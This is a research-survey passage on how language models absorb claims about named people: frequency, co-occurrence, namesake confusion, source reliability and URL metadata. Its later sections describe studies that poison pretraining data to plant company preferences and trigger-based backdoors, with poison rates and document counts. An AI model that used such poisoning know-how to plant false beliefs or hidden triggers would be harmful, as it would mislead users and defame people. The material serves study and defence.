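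Li proposes that a model's knowledge depends on "effective mention frequency", meaning the number of training documents that attach a particular fact to the right name. Fame is only a rough guide to this number. Among 345 computer scientists, average recognition rose from 7 per cent for those with fewer than 100 citations to 59 per cent for those with more than 10,000, but citations and a related index together explained only about 35 per cent of the variation. Even a famous entity can have facts that few pages mention, such as the year a bridge opened. For institutions and places with articles in at least 16 language editions of Wikipedia, models got the name right 72.8 per cent of the time and the founding or opening year 47.3 per cent.

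Timing seems to matter too. Li and Shi compared recognition of 258 news events with daily visits to their Wikipedia articles. Peak daily visits explained 34 per cent of the variation in recognition, and how long public interest lasted explained only another 4.5 per cent. They think this is because most documents about a story appear at its peak. By the same reasoning, a false story that dozens of sites copy in one week could influence a model more than a single page that people visit for years, although the study covered only real events.

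Asking a model how well it knows somebody is a poor substitute for these tests. When Li and Shi had models choose which of two names they recognised better, the choices followed how widely known the names were among all the models and bore almost no relation to what the model making the choice had been able to recall.

### Ten false pages

Suppose a private person has twenty true pages about them, four of which name their employer, and a celebrity has a million, of which 200,000 name their employer. Suppose also that each person has ten false pages that name the wrong employer.

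| | Private person | Celebrity |
|---|---|---|
| True pages | 20 | 1,000,000 |
| False pages | 10 | 10 |
| False share of all pages | 33% | 0.001% |
| True pages that name the employer | 4 | 200,000 |
| False share of pages that name an employer | 71% | 0.005% |

If a model reproduced the proportions in its training text, it would usually name the wrong employer for the private person and almost never for the celebrity. The last row matters most, because pages about a person's holidays or hobbies do not contradict a false employer. For the same reason, fame offers less protection for minor details. If only 40 of the million pages mentioned where the celebrity went to primary school, ten false ones would make up 20 per cent of the pages on that question.

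Repeating pages in the training data can make the imbalance worse. In the Olmo team's example of a training mixture, the pages with the highest quality scores appear seven times. If the ten false pages scored that well and the four true ones appeared only once, the share of false pages would rise from 71 to 95 per cent.

Real models do not copy proportions this neatly. At about ten documents, BLOOM-176B answered only a quarter of questions correctly, so a model might learn neither the false employer nor the true one, and then either refuse to answer or invent a third. The wording of the question also matters, because mentioning AlgorithmWatch makes different answers likely than giving only the person's name. The example shows how much less competition a false claim faces when the person is obscure, but it cannot predict how often a chatbot will repeat the claim. To measure that, researchers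 have to plant claims in training data and count how often models repeat them.

It is also hard to tell from a finished model how many pages supported a claim. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025) describes attempts to estimate from a model's internal representations how often words had appeared in its training data. The estimates were fairly good for how often an answer appeared, but only marginally better than a simple baseline for how often a subject and an answer appeared together, which is the count that would matter here.

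### Words that appear together

A page can make a model more likely to produce a false claim without stating that claim, because a model learns in pretraining to predict whatever words tend to follow a name.

In *Impact of Co-occurrence on Factual Knowledge of Large Language Models*, Kang and Choi (2023) call the resulting error co-occurrence bias, in which a model ranks a word that often appears near the subject above the correct answer. In one of their hypothetical examples, a model names Toronto as the capital of Canada because "Toronto" appears with "Canada" more often than "Ottawa" does. In another, it names Hillary as Barack Obama's wife. Kang and Choi tested facts covering 41 kinds of relation, such as capitals, and found that models had trouble recalling those whose subject and answer seldom appeared together. Fine-tuning on a set of facts that excluded the most frequent pairings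 helped models memorise the rare facts in that set, but not recall rare facts outside it.

*Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's 'Factual' Predictions* (2022) estimated that about 18.5 per cent of the predictions of BERT-base, a small model that fills in missing words, depended on which answer appeared most often with the subject. The estimate for the larger version of BERT was 19.8 per cent, so size did not remove the effect. Both models are far smaller than those behind today's chatbots, and the percentages may not apply to them.

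The problem also affects later training. *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models* (Zhang, Li and Wu, 2024) found that models fine-tuned on a few texts about a new fact tend to learn which words appear together instead of the fact itself. These word patterns can be enough to complete a familiar sentence, but they are a poor basis for reasoning.

Microsoft's Copilot, which also ran on OpenAI's models, presented the court reporter in Heise's account, who appears to be Martin Bernklau, as a criminal. Co-occurrence is a plausible explanation. A court reporter's name appears at the top of many articles about abuse, fraud or murder. Human readers know that the byline names the writer, not the accused, but a model that has mainly learned which words go together links the reporter strongly to the crimes and only weakly to his job.

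Copilot can search the web, so it may have made the mistake while reading his articles rather than while drawing on its stored knowledge. Either way, the only pages he could have asked anyone to delete were his own articles. Judges, defence lawyers and academics who study extremism face the same risk, especially if they rarely appear online in other contexts.

### Two people, one name

When two people share a name, the model starts from the same tokens for both, and only the surrounding words can separate them. In *On Entity Identification in Language Models*, Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025) examined how well five models separate such entities internally. They collected the hidden states each model produced for many mentions of a name and checked whether the states formed a separate cluster for each entity. A score of 1 meant perfect separation.

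When different entities shared a name, the best layer of each model scored between 0.8 and 0.9 at separating them. In Llama 2 7B, the score rose from 0.38 before the first layer to 0.87 at layer 8. The model's states for Georgia the country and Georgia the American state were mixed together at the start but clearly separate by layer 8. The models did somewhat worse at grouping different names for one entity, scoring between 0.66 and 0.8.

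These results would probably be worse for a private person. The researchers left out entities with fewer than five mentions in their data. They also fed in each sentence twice and measured the second mention of the name, when the model had already processed the words that followed the first. In ordinary use, a model reading "John Smith, the plumber from Leeds" processes the name before it reaches the description. If a user asks only "Who is John Smith?", the model has no description to tell it which John Smith the user means.

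Models also recognise people less often when their names are common. After adjusting for citations, Li found that models recognised researchers with common East Asian surnames 22.6 per cent of the time and those with distinctive names 44.6 per cent. Eric Mitchell, who led the work on DPO, a widely used training method, had a recognition rate of only 57 per cent. Li's explanation is that a film director and several unrelated professionals dominate the web pages that mention that name. Databases also confuse people who share a name. Li found that OpenAlex, the source of his citation counts, had credited some computer scientists with papers by namesakes in chemistry, atmospheric science or medicine.

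### Namesakes in supplied documents

Researchers have tested for mix-ups most directly by giving models documents about several people with the same name. For *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*, Chiang and Lee (2024) built AmbigBio, a set of 500 names from Wikipedia, each shared by 4.6 people on average. For each name, they retrieved five Wikipedia passages, which together usually covered about two of the namesakes, and told a model to use them to write a biography with citations.

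Llama 2 13B wrote that Dick Hanley was born in 1936 and died in 1970. The birth year belongs to a swimmer and the year of death to an American football figure. A standard measure called FActScore gave the passage 100 per cent, because it splits a text into small claims and checks each one separately:

FActScore = claims that Wikipedia supports / all claims

D-FActScore, Chiang and Lee's corrected version of FActScore, groups the claims that a reader would take to be about one person, then checks each group against one person's Wikipedia page. The difference between the two scores shows how much a model mixes people up.

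Human annotators scored 100 biographies from each of three models. Llama 2 13B fell from 94.8 per cent on the standard measure to 78.4 on the corrected one, and Tulu 2 13B from 91.9 to 83.2. ChatGPT, then running GPT-3.5, fell only from 98.3 to 92.1. Llama's texts read as though they described one person but combined facts about 1.7 people on average, whereas ChatGPT usually wrote a separate biography for each person. In an automatic test on all 500 names, the much larger Llama 2 70B did little better than the 13B version. When a model wrote about only one of several namesakes, it chose the most famous, judged by visits to their Wikipedia pages, in only 45 to 55 per cent of cases.

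Lee, Ye and Choi (2024), in *AmbigDocs*, used questions instead of biographies. They generated 36,098 of them from Wikipedia pages about entities with the same name, with an average of 2.9 correct answers each. One was when Senator Grundy served in the United States Senate. Felix Grundy served from 1829 to 1838 and Joseph R. Grundy from 1929 to 1930. The researchers sorted the replies into five types:

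- a complete answer gives every correct answer with the full name it belongs to;
- a partial answer does this for only some of them;
- an ambiguous answer gives one without saying which person it concerns;
- a merged answer gives several as though they were about one person;
- the model gives no answer.

Llama 2 7B merged the two men named Grundy into a single senator who served in both centuries, while GPT-4 separated them. GPT-4 still gave complete answers to only about 38 per cent of the questions. When the researchers put two worked examples in the prompt, that rose to 58 per cent, and Mistral 7B improved from about 33 to 43 per cent.

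The researchers also gave the models one document at a time, to check that the questions were not too hard. To score a reply, they took the share of the answer's words that it contained for each person, multiplied it by the share of that person's identifying words that it contained, and averaged the results across people. All five models scored between 0.70 and 0.80 with one document, but below 0.5 with several. The models could find the facts but had trouble matching them to the right name when they had several documents.

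Pham, Ngo and colleagues (2024), in *Who's Who*, found the same drop with a dataset called WhoQA. Each of its 5,152 questions is about a property such as occupation or date of birth, and has two to eight different correct answers because the name in it is shared. One question is about the occupation of George Washington, the name of a president, an inventor and a jazz trombonist. The researchers tested 11 models with one person's text at a time, with all the texts together, and with all the texts plus examples and a warning that the texts conflicted. When the models had all the texts, a reply counted as correct only if it included every answer. The table gives the percentages for five of the models.

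| Model | One text | All texts, no warning | All texts, with warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 97.8 | 83.8 | 86.1 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 97.1 | 53.7 | 64.2 |
| GPT-3.5 | 97.9 | 36.0 | 58.9 |
| Qwen1.5 72B | 95.9 | 28.2 | 66.8 |
| Gemma 1.1 7B | 91.8 | 12.7 | 34.4 |

A low score can have very different consequences for the people concerned. The researchers read up to 100 replies from each model that contained none of the correct answers. GPT-3.5 declined to answer in 99 per cent of these failures, often explaining that several people had that name and asking which one the user meant, which is safe but not very helpful. Qwen1.5 72B declined in only 8 per cent of its failures. In the rest, it often gave one person's details and left out the others, so a user would not know that other people shared the name.

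All three tests used Wikipedia, where page titles often include a label, such as "(swimmer)", to distinguish namesakes. Ordinary web pages rarely have one. But the models tested date from 2024 or earlier, and today's models are far better at reading long and confusing documents. They may well make fewer of these mistakes, though the scores above don't measure how many fewer.

One recent test covers newer models, though it concerns a simpler problem than telling apart two people with the same name. In *Can Large Language Models Really Recognize Your Name?*, Pham, Kairouz and colleagues (2026) collected more than 12,000 real human names that differ by one letter from the name of a place, organisation, disease syndrome, mineral or bacterium. They put the names into short texts and asked 12 models, including GPT-5, to find the people. The models found 20 to 40 per cent fewer of these names than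 of popular American first names. Popular chatbots classified the surname Adomite, which looks like the name of a mineral, as a substance. Newer models generally missed fewer names, but even the strongest missed up to 20 per cent on average.

Ashley MacIsaac's case resembles the Grundy question, because the articles that Google's software attached to him were about a man who shared only his surname. MacIsaac is an established musician, and in a training corpus the pages about his music would probably far outnumber any that linked him to another man's crimes. But a search summary draws on the few pages the software has just fetched, so his prominence did not protect him. If two of five pages are about somebody else, 40 per cent of the material is about the wrong person.

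Pham, Kairouz and colleagues cite similar mistakes by credit agencies, which marked people's files as criminal because their names resembled those of people under government sanctions. An AI summary also joins the two people's lives in fluent prose, as Llama did with the two Dick Hanleys. Anyone who checked the claims about MacIsaac one by one, by surname, would have found a real article reporting the conviction.

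## Whether models take account of who is speaking

ArchZine's owner apparently used a real journalist's name to look credible to Google News. Such a name may or may not also make a language model more likely to absorb the page's claims. If it doesn't, an impostor article spreads its claims roughly as effectively as an anonymous article with the same text, although it can still mislead a model about who wrote it. This also matters for defence, because better information about sources helps only if models can use it.

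### Learning which source is reliable

A model can learn from its training text that one source is more accurate than another. For *Taken out of context*, Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023) invented 60 chatbots and fine-tuned GPT-3 on descriptions of them from two fictional news outlets, TechNews and BusinessNews, which described each chatbot differently. For 40 of the chatbots, the training text also included unattributed descriptions, each matching one outlet's version. The researchers then asked the model about the other 20. It gave TechNews's version 98 per cent of the time when all the unattributed descriptions had matched TechNews, 92 per cent when three-quarters had, and 60 per cent when half had.

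Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, asked whether a source's record also changes how much a model learns from that source later. They gave each of 4,000 famous people, such as Cleopatra and Socrates, an alias, a random string such as "xyz". They wrote short definitions linking each alias to a name. Each definition began with one of two tags, also random strings, which marked it as reliable or unreliable. The tags meant nothing to the model beforehand, so it could learn to treat them differently only through training.

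In the first stage, the researchers fine-tuned Pythia, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters, on these definitions and on questions and answers that used only the aliases. If a definition had the reliable tag, answers about its alias were true of the person it named. For example, if a reliable definition linked "xyz" to Cleopatra, an answer might give xyz's occupation as queen. If a definition had the unreliable tag, the answers were never true of that person. Definitions and questions were separate documents, so the model had to connect them through the alias.

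In the second stage, the model trained on definitions of new aliases for other famous people. A third of the definitions had the reliable tag, a third had the unreliable tag, and a third had a tag the model had not seen before. This time the training data included no questions, so treating the tags differently brought no benefit in training. The researchers then asked the model six questions about each new alias, covering gender, birth, death, region, occupation and nationality. The model answered more accurately about aliases defined with the reliable tag than about those defined with the unreliable one.

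Krasheninnikov and colleagues call the effect small but significant. They repeated the experiment 20 times and show the gap in graphs instead of giving a single number. The effect was noticeable in Pythia models with at least 1 billion parameters and grew with model size, perhaps because the task requires facts about famous people that smaller models haven't learned. It also appeared in Llama 2 7B, but the results were unclear for T5-3B, which has a different design.

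When the researchers asked directly for the name behind an alias, the gap between the reliable and unreliable tags was wider than before. But the model did even better on definitions with the new tag than on those with the reliable tag. The researchers could not explain this result, which did not fit the others, and the reliable tag came out ahead when they combined the two stages into one. If the result for the new tag carries over to web pages, a model might learn to discount sites with a bad record but not new impostor sites, which have no record.

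In another variation, which is closer to impersonation, the researchers made the tags slightly less dependable, so that 5 per cent of the definitions with the reliable tag were false and 5 per cent of those with the unreliable tag were true. The model absorbed the false definitions with the reliable tag more than the true ones with the unreliable tag, even though questions and answers in the same training text contradicted the false ones. A model can therefore absorb a false claim more readily when its source is usually reliable, at least in this artificial setting.

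Putting the tag at the end of the definition eliminated the effect on the direct questions and weakened it on the others. This is probably because a model predicts text from left to right, so it had already predicted the name by the time it reached the tag. A byline at the top of an article might therefore have more influence than a credit at the bottom.

The researchers' main explanation involves gradients, which are the weight adjustments that training computes from each document. For aliases the model had not yet trained on, they compared the gradient from a definition with the gradients from questions about the same alias:

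alignment = average of cos(gradient of definition, gradient of question)

The cosine is 1 when two gradients point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. The cosine was higher for definitions with the reliable tag, so learning one of them also moved the model closer to the right answers. It is still unclear why the gradients line up this way. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) suggests instead that the model infers how reliable a source is because that best explains the rest of its training text.

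Krasheninnikov and colleagues also trained a simple classifier on the model's hidden states to predict which tag had introduced an alias. The classifier failed when the tag was in its usual place at the front. So the model probably doesn't look up a claim's source when it answers, and the source probably matters only during training. If commercial models work the same way, a model that later learns a site is fake would not automatically drop the claims it absorbed from that site.

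### Famous names in planted documents

Slocum and colleagues ran a more realistic test in their work on synthetic document fine-tuning. They had Anthropic's Claude rewrite their final set of planted documents in three ways. In one version, Claude replaced all the invented people and institutions with well-known, credible ones. In another it replaced them with different but believable inventions, and in the third it removed all affiliations and other signs of authority. It changed as little else as possible. Models each trained on one version believed the false claims to about the same degree.

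Replacing technical terms with everyday language lowered models' belief in the claims on some tests, especially one that described the claims in highly technical terms. But this rewriting also made the documents more generic, so it is unclear whether the change in vocabulary caused the drop.

Other changes had much larger effects. In a separate test, the researchers started with poor documents that contradicted the planted story in places, referred to it vaguely and contained unfilled placeholders such as "[Name Here]". Belief in the story rose substantially when Claude rewrote the documents to be consistent with it or to state it more directly. Making them look more realistic had much less effect. This suggests that an impostor site would influence a model more by repeating the same clear claim on many pages than by putting a famous name on them.

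### How both results can hold

Krasheninnikov and colleagues made it easy for models to learn which sources were reliable. Each tag was always the same string, and in the main experiment it predicted perfectly whether a definition was true. Real names are much weaker signals. A university's name appears in accurate reports, false ones, jokes and advertisements, and a model may learn little in pretraining about how often claims that mention it are true.

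Slocum and colleagues' documents all supported the same claim, so the model also had no reason to choose between sources. In Berglund and colleagues' experiment, the two outlets contradicted each other about every chatbot, and the model learned to follow the more reliable outlet even when that outlet was right only three times out of four.

The number of documents may matter most. The final set contained 40,000, but about 10,000 were enough to produce high belief in the more plausible claims. With that much repetition, a small advantage from famous names could be impossible to see. Suppose a model starts out treating a claim as 1,000 times more likely to be false than true, and each page from a respected source doubles the odds that it is true, while each anonymous page multiplies them by 1.5.

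| Pages | Probability after respected pages | Probability after anonymous pages |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 51% | 5% |
| 40 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

Training does not follow this arithmetic, and pages that copy each other are not independent evidence. But the example shows how a name could matter a great deal for ten pages and hardly at all for 40,000. Most people whose identities are stolen are closer to the ten-page case. Slocum and colleagues' test therefore doesn't rule out an effect of famous names when there are only a few false pages, and nobody has measured that yet.

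### Training with source addresses attached

Developers usually discard a page's address before training, so a model learns about the source only from the text itself. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) describe a method, MeCo, that places the site's domain, such as en.wikipedia.org, in front of each document for the first 90 per cent of pretraining. The model can use the domain to predict the text but is not trained to predict the domain itself.

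The last 10 per cent of training uses ordinary text without addresses, because people normally question the model without giving one. When the researchers left this phase out, a model with 1.6 billion parameters averaged 50.3 per cent on ten standard tests, compared with 55.7 per cent for ordinary training. With the final phase, it scored 56.7 per cent. An ordinary model needed 240 billion tokens to reach that score, while the MeCo model needed 160 billion, a third fewer. The researchers trained each model only once because of the cost, though they estimate chance variation is small.

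They then replaced every domain with a random code, so that all pages from Wikipedia, for example, began with the same meaningless string. The average score was again 56.7 per cent. A model therefore seems to benefit from being able to tell which documents belong together, and it doesn't need to recognise the site's name. Keeping only the last part of the address, such as "org", raised the score less, to 56.2 per cent, while short topic labels written by another model raised it to 56.6.

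Gao and colleagues suggest two possible reasons. The model may learn to give more weight to useful sources, or it may simply organise what it learns better, without giving any source more weight. Only the first would protect it against a bad site. An earlier experiment by Allen-Zhu and Li, which Gao and colleagues describe, gives the first explanation some support, though it used only two artificial sources. Putting a special token in front of generated biographies helped a model memorise them, which Allen-Zhu and Li took to mean that it had learned to recognise a good source.

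Grouping by domain would help with some impostor pages but not others. The articles that ArchZine published under Kayser-Bril's name would be grouped with the rest of ArchZine, apart from his real work at AlgorithmWatch. But the article that a stranger sold to *Science* under the name Caroline Williams would be grouped with genuine *Science* articles, because a domain identifies the publisher, not the author.

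The effect of a domain that imitates a newspaper's address is harder to predict. If a model receives addresses as random codes, the imitation would look like any other new site, but if it receives them as readable text, the imitation would resemble the real address. MeCo models respond to how an address reads. When the researchers put made-up addresses such as www.factquizmaster.com in front of the test questions, the average score rose from 56.7 to 57.2 per cent, while an ordinary model's score barely changed. Real addresses could have larger effects. On one set of common-sense questions asked without worked examples, the MeCo model scored 60.9 per cent with the address of a trivia site and 53.6 per cent with that of 4chan, a forum known for offensive posts. These tests show that an address affects how a model answers, but not that it affects which claims the model learns.

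### Which information about a source helps

Later studies agree that addresses help but disagree about the details. In *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025) trained models with 1.5 billion parameters, mixing pages with and without addresses throughout training instead of leaving the pages without addresses until the end. With full addresses, a model needed 60 billion tokens to match an ordinary model trained on 100 billion. This advantage almost vanished when the test prompts didn't include five worked examples. The researchers could not reproduce MeCo's gain, possibly because they used different data and tests.

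They also tried labelling pages by topic and by educational quality, but neither helped. A follow-up paper, *Beyond URLs* (Fan, Hashemi and colleagues, 2025), found that the labels had been too coarse. The earlier quality score had only three levels in practice, and a version about ten times finer improved results.

| Information placed before each page | Average score on nine tests (%) |
|---|---|
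| None | 46.7 |
| Full address | 47.7 |
| Domain only | 47.2 |
| Rest of the address, after the domain | 46.9 |
| Quality score, three levels | 46.6 |
| Quality score, fine | 47.3 |
| Topic and format, 576 combinations | 46.7 |
| Topic and format, free description | 47.3 |

All the differences are about one percentage point or less. The part of an address after the domain often summarises the page, as in "/wiki/Metadata", so some of the benefit of a full address comes from information about the page's content rather than its publisher. The quality score is also a poor measure of reliability, because classifiers of this kind respond to style.

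Fan, Hashemi and colleagues also used 2,157 *Guardian* articles by 13 authors to test whether a model's hidden states reveal who wrote a text. Models trained with addresses did better than ordinary ones. The test measures writing style, so such a model might in principle detect that an article under Williams's name does not read like her work, though the researchers did not test forged bylines.

*MAPLE* (Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos, 2026) comes closest to testing whether a model can use a source to choose between conflicting facts. The researchers trained models on news articles, with or without each article's web address, country and continent. They then asked questions whose answers depend on the country, such as which agency publishes the census. They asked each question in two versions, changing only the country and continent given with it, and checked whether the model's preference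 shifted to the right answer each time.

Among models with 1 billion parameters, the one trained with this information switched correctly in 7.78 per cent of cases and the one trained without it in 6.04 per cent. At 3 billion parameters, the figures were 24.13 and 21.36 per cent. Size made far more difference than the added information, although the benefit of that information also grew with size. Both answers in each pair were true somewhere, so the test is weak evidence of how a model handles a true claim and a false one about the same person.

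### Source names in the prompt

A model may also receive a claim and the name of its source in the prompt, as it does when a chatbot searches the web. Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026), in *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, tested this with 132 real news sites and 13 models, including GPT-5. They asked for a number, such as the percentage of Americans who thought of God as a judge in 1973. Then they told the model that a particular site gave a certain answer, anywhere from a third of the true figure to three times as much, and asked again. They measured how well the models distinguished between sources as

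source discernment = ρ(|P₁ − P₂|, R)

where P₁ and P₂ are the model's first and second answers, R is an independent rating of the site's reliability, and ρ is a rank correlation. A high value means that the model changes its answer more for reliable sites.

The models scored close to chance. A site's popularity influenced them about twice as much as its reliability, though neither had much effect. Newer and larger models were better at accepting corrections that brought them closer to the truth, but no better at distinguishing between sources. Some simple instructions helped, such as telling the model to rate the site's reliability before answering. Most of the models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better.

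One possible explanation is that models don't know which sites are reliable. But some also misuse this information when the prompt states it. On a question with four options, suppose a source is right with probability r and spreads its errors evenly over the other three. By Bayes' rule, hearing its answer should change the log-odds of that answer by

ln(3r / (1 − r))

When a question has four possible answers, a source that is right 90 per cent of the time should raise the log-odds of the answer it gives by 3.3. A source that is right 25 per cent of the time is no better than guessing and should not change them, and one that is right less often should make its answer less likely. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026) found that two open models, Gemma and Qwen, moved towards the source's answer even when the prompt stated that the source was right 0 per cent of the time.

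Whether models take account of a source's reliability depends on the model and the test. In *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026), Gemma followed a wrong answer 1.3 per cent of the time when the prompt described the answer's source as 20 per cent reliable, and 58.6 per cent of the time when it described the source as 90 per cent reliable. Claude's rate rose from 2.6 to 20.3 per cent, while GPT-5.4's changed little.

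Models don't always ignore a source when told to. *The SMeL Test* (2025) gave models one reliable and one unreliable document and told them to leave the unreliable one out of a summary. When the unreliable document came from Reddit, it still influenced 60 to 79 per cent of summaries by OpenAI's GPT-4o and 61 to 87 per cent of those by its o3 model, depending on the reliable source used.

There is also evidence that a famous name can add credibility. *Brand-as-Memory* (2026) found that models that read both images and text treat some news brands as more credible than others, broadly in line with ratings from the website Media Bias/Fact Check. The study covered only eight outlets. It also warns that someone could use a trusted brand to make dubious content seem credible. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026) cites work by Khan and colleagues that also found that models systematically prefer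 some named sources over others.

In all these experiments, the source label was supplied as part of the set-up, so the model did not have to check it. An impostor page, however, has a false label. A model that gave more weight to reliable sources would be less influenced by anonymous junk but more vulnerable to a convincing forgery, unless something such as a cryptographic signature confirmed who had published the page.

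### An experiment with impostor domains

None of these studies tests an impostor domain. Krasheninnikov and colleagues used meaningless tags, Slocum and colleagues changed names inside documents, and the studies of web addresses trained models with real ones. A direct test would plant the same false claims under real and impostor domains and compare how many a model learns from each.

Researchers could invent 1,200 people and write ten true pages about each, naming an employer. They would then add false pages that name a different employer, and assign each person at random to one of four versions:

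- the false pages have the domain of an established newspaper;
- they have a domain that differs from the newspaper's by one letter;
- they have an unknown domain and the byline of a well-known reporter at the newspaper;
- they have an unknown domain and no byline.

Within each version, a third of the people would have ten false pages each, a third 100 and a third 1,000. This would show whether a trusted name matters most when there are few pages. At 500 tokens each, the 444,000 false pages would total about 222 million tokens, or 0.14 per cent of the 160 billion that Gao and colleagues used.

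The researchers would train three models on this text, one with readable domains, one with domains replaced by random codes and one with no domains. The first two would finish training on plain text, as in MeCo. They would then ask each model where the invented people work, without mentioning a source. The three versions that have no byline would look identical to the model without domains, so any difference in its results between them would show how much the results vary by chance.

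If the imitation domain worked as well as the newspaper's own when addresses were readable, but no better than an unknown domain when they were scrambled, its spelling would have misled the model. Developers could then scramble addresses to remove the risk while keeping the benefit of grouping. If the reporter's byline made a model trained without domains more likely to learn false claims, a stolen name would add credibility even in ordinary training. If all four versions worked equally well at every number of pages, impersonation would add nothing to the effect of the claim itself, and attaching addresses would not protect against the claim.

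Gao and colleagues estimate that training a model with 1.6 billion parameters takes roughly 1,500 hours on a single graphics processor. The three models would therefore need about 4,500 hours, which many university laboratories could provide. Larger models might behave differently, since the effect Krasheninnikov and colleagues found grew with model size.

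## Experiments that plant claims about named entities in training

Several teams have run simpler experiments in which they planted claims about companies, places and invented people in training text, then measured how far the trained models accepted them. The planted text ranges from under two thousand tokens per claim to several million, partly because the teams defined success very differently.

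### Preferences between companies

*Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2024) reported the first experiment to plant preferences between named companies during pretraining. The researchers trained models with 604 million to 7 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens each. Planted text made up 0.1 per cent of those tokens.

Zhang and colleagues chose 50 pairs of competitors, such as Citroen and Renault or Pfizer and Moderna, and picked at random which one to favour. They added 50 factual comparisons with false answers, for example that Napoleon was born before Julius Caesar. For each pair, GPT-4o wrote 50 questions with answers. Forty went into the training text as short chats in which an assistant always took the planted side, and the other ten served as a test. The attack succeeded on a test question if

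P(answer for the planted side | question) > P(answer for the other side | question)

The researchers then turned the models into chatbots with two more rounds of training, one on example answers and one on pairs of better and worse answers. The models still favoured the company or false fact promoted in the planted text more than models that had never read that text. The paper shows the size of the shift only in graphs. The preference appears without a special trigger phrase, so it could affect anyone who asks about the two companies.

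In the same study, the researchers planted three behaviours that do depend on a trigger phrase. Two of them, producing gibberish and repeating a confidential prompt, survived the later training, but the third, ignoring safety rules, did not. The researchers tried lower poison rates only for gibberish, which still worked at 0.001 per cent, so they did not establish how little text is needed to plant a preference for a company.

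At 0.1 per cent, the planted text came to 100 million tokens. If the researchers spread it evenly, each of the 100 pairs got about a million tokens and each of the 4,000 chats got about 25,000. A chat of this kind is a few lines long, so the models must have read each one hundreds of times. The chats also carried the formatting marks that existing chatbots use. Ordinary web pages seldom contain these marks, so a filter could easily find them.

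### Smaller doses and what fine-tuning removes

Graf and colleagues, who estimated how many planted comments reach training data, also tested how such comments affect a model. They used three of the same pairs: Citroen and Renault, Boeing and Airbus, and Pfizer and Moderna. For each pair, they wrote 60 short questions and answers by hand, planted 40 and kept 20 for testing. They trained separate models for each pair, at five sizes and three poison rates, on web text from the Olmo 3 pool. They then fine-tuned the models on chat and safety data with no planted text.

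The score is how often a model assigns a higher probability to the answer for the planted company than to the same answer with the names swapped. Models without planted text scored between 51 and 57 per cent. The table gives the increase over those models' scores in percentage points, averaged over the three pairs.

| Parameters | Planted tokens at 0.001% | Rise at 0.001% | After fine-tuning | Rise at 0.1% | After fine-tuning |
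|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 26,000 | 3.0 | 1.8 | 18.6 | 7.4 |
| 150 million | 60,000 | 4.7 | 3.1 | 20.1 | 5.6 |
| 260 million | 104,000 | 6.5 | 4.2 | 19.6 | 4.9 |
| 709 million | 284,000 | 11.1 | 1.5 | 20.7 | 0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | 520,000 | 11.2 | 2.3 | 19.0 | 2.6 |

The models were trained on about 40 tokens per parameter, so the largest was trained on 1.3 billion × 40 = 52 billion tokens, and 0.001 per cent of that is 520,000. At roughly 50 tokens each, this is about 10,400 comments, so each of the 40 texts appeared in the training data about 260 times. If only 0.13 per cent of attempts succeed, an attacker would have to try about 8 million pages to get that many comments into the training set.

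At a fixed poison rate, larger models are trained on more planted text, which probably explains much of the rise down the third column. Models trained on similar amounts of planted text shifted by similar amounts, even when the rates differed tenfold. The 65-million model at 0.01 per cent and the 709-million model at 0.001 per cent were both trained on around 270,000 planted tokens, and their scores rose by 9.5 and 11.1 points. At around 2.7 million tokens, the same two models rose by 18.6 and 17.6 points. The increases were less similar at 500,000 to 600,000 tokens, where the 150-million model rose by 16.0 points and the largest by 11.2.

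Fine-tuning removed most of the effect, especially in the larger models. At the highest rate, the smallest model kept about 40 per cent of its shift and the two largest kept less than 15 per cent. The two or three points that remained in the largest model may be little more than noise, because each pair had only 20 test questions and a hundredfold increase in planted text hardly changed the result. However, the difference was positive at every size and rate in the table.

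Graf and colleagues also planted the texts without question and answer labels, which is closest to how people write comments. Before fine-tuning, this worked almost as well as the chat format, raising the largest model's score by 18.2 points at 0.1 per cent. After fine-tuning, the model scored 0.3 points below its clean counterpart.

This result is hard to reconcile with the earlier study. At 0.1 per cent, the largest model was trained on about 52 million tokens about a single pair of companies, probably some fifty times as many as Zhang and colleagues used per pair, yet the preference almost disappeared. The two teams used different fine-tuning data, and the earlier planted text covered a hundred pairs instead of one, but neither study shows which difference matters. The models may also have kept part of the preference in a form the test did not detect, since nothing in the fine-tuning was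 meant to correct it.

### Why 250 documents are enough for gibberish

The often-cited figure of 250 poisoned documents comes from *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, in which Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. In half of the runs, they used about 20 tokens of training text per parameter. In the other runs, they trained models with 600 million and 2 billion parameters on half or twice that amount. They placed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random in the training text.

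Each planted document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then 400 to 900 randomly chosen tokens. To test a model, the researchers had it continue ordinary passages with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of the results:

perplexity = exp(average of −ln P(token))

The researchers counted an increase of more than 50 in perplexity, which is low for predictable text and very high for gibberish, as success. With 250 planted documents, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size, but 100 documents were not enough. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035 per cent of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016 per cent of the largest's. The attack on the largest model did not require more planted documents, even though that model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

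Souly and colleagues found the same pattern with a phrase that made a 6.9-billion-parameter model switch from English to German, and with harmful instructions planted during fine-tuning. In the fine-tuning test, increasing the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

These results do not show that 250 pages can change a model's answers about a person. No honest page contains the trigger phrase, so adding clean text never contradicts the planted documents. A person's name does appear on honest pages, and a larger crawl will usually find more of them. If an attacker plants 250 false pages about someone who has 50 true ones, 83 per cent of the pages are false. If a crawl 20 times as large finds 1,000 true pages, the false share falls to 20 per cent, whereas gibberish would still follow the trigger phrase in every document that contains it.

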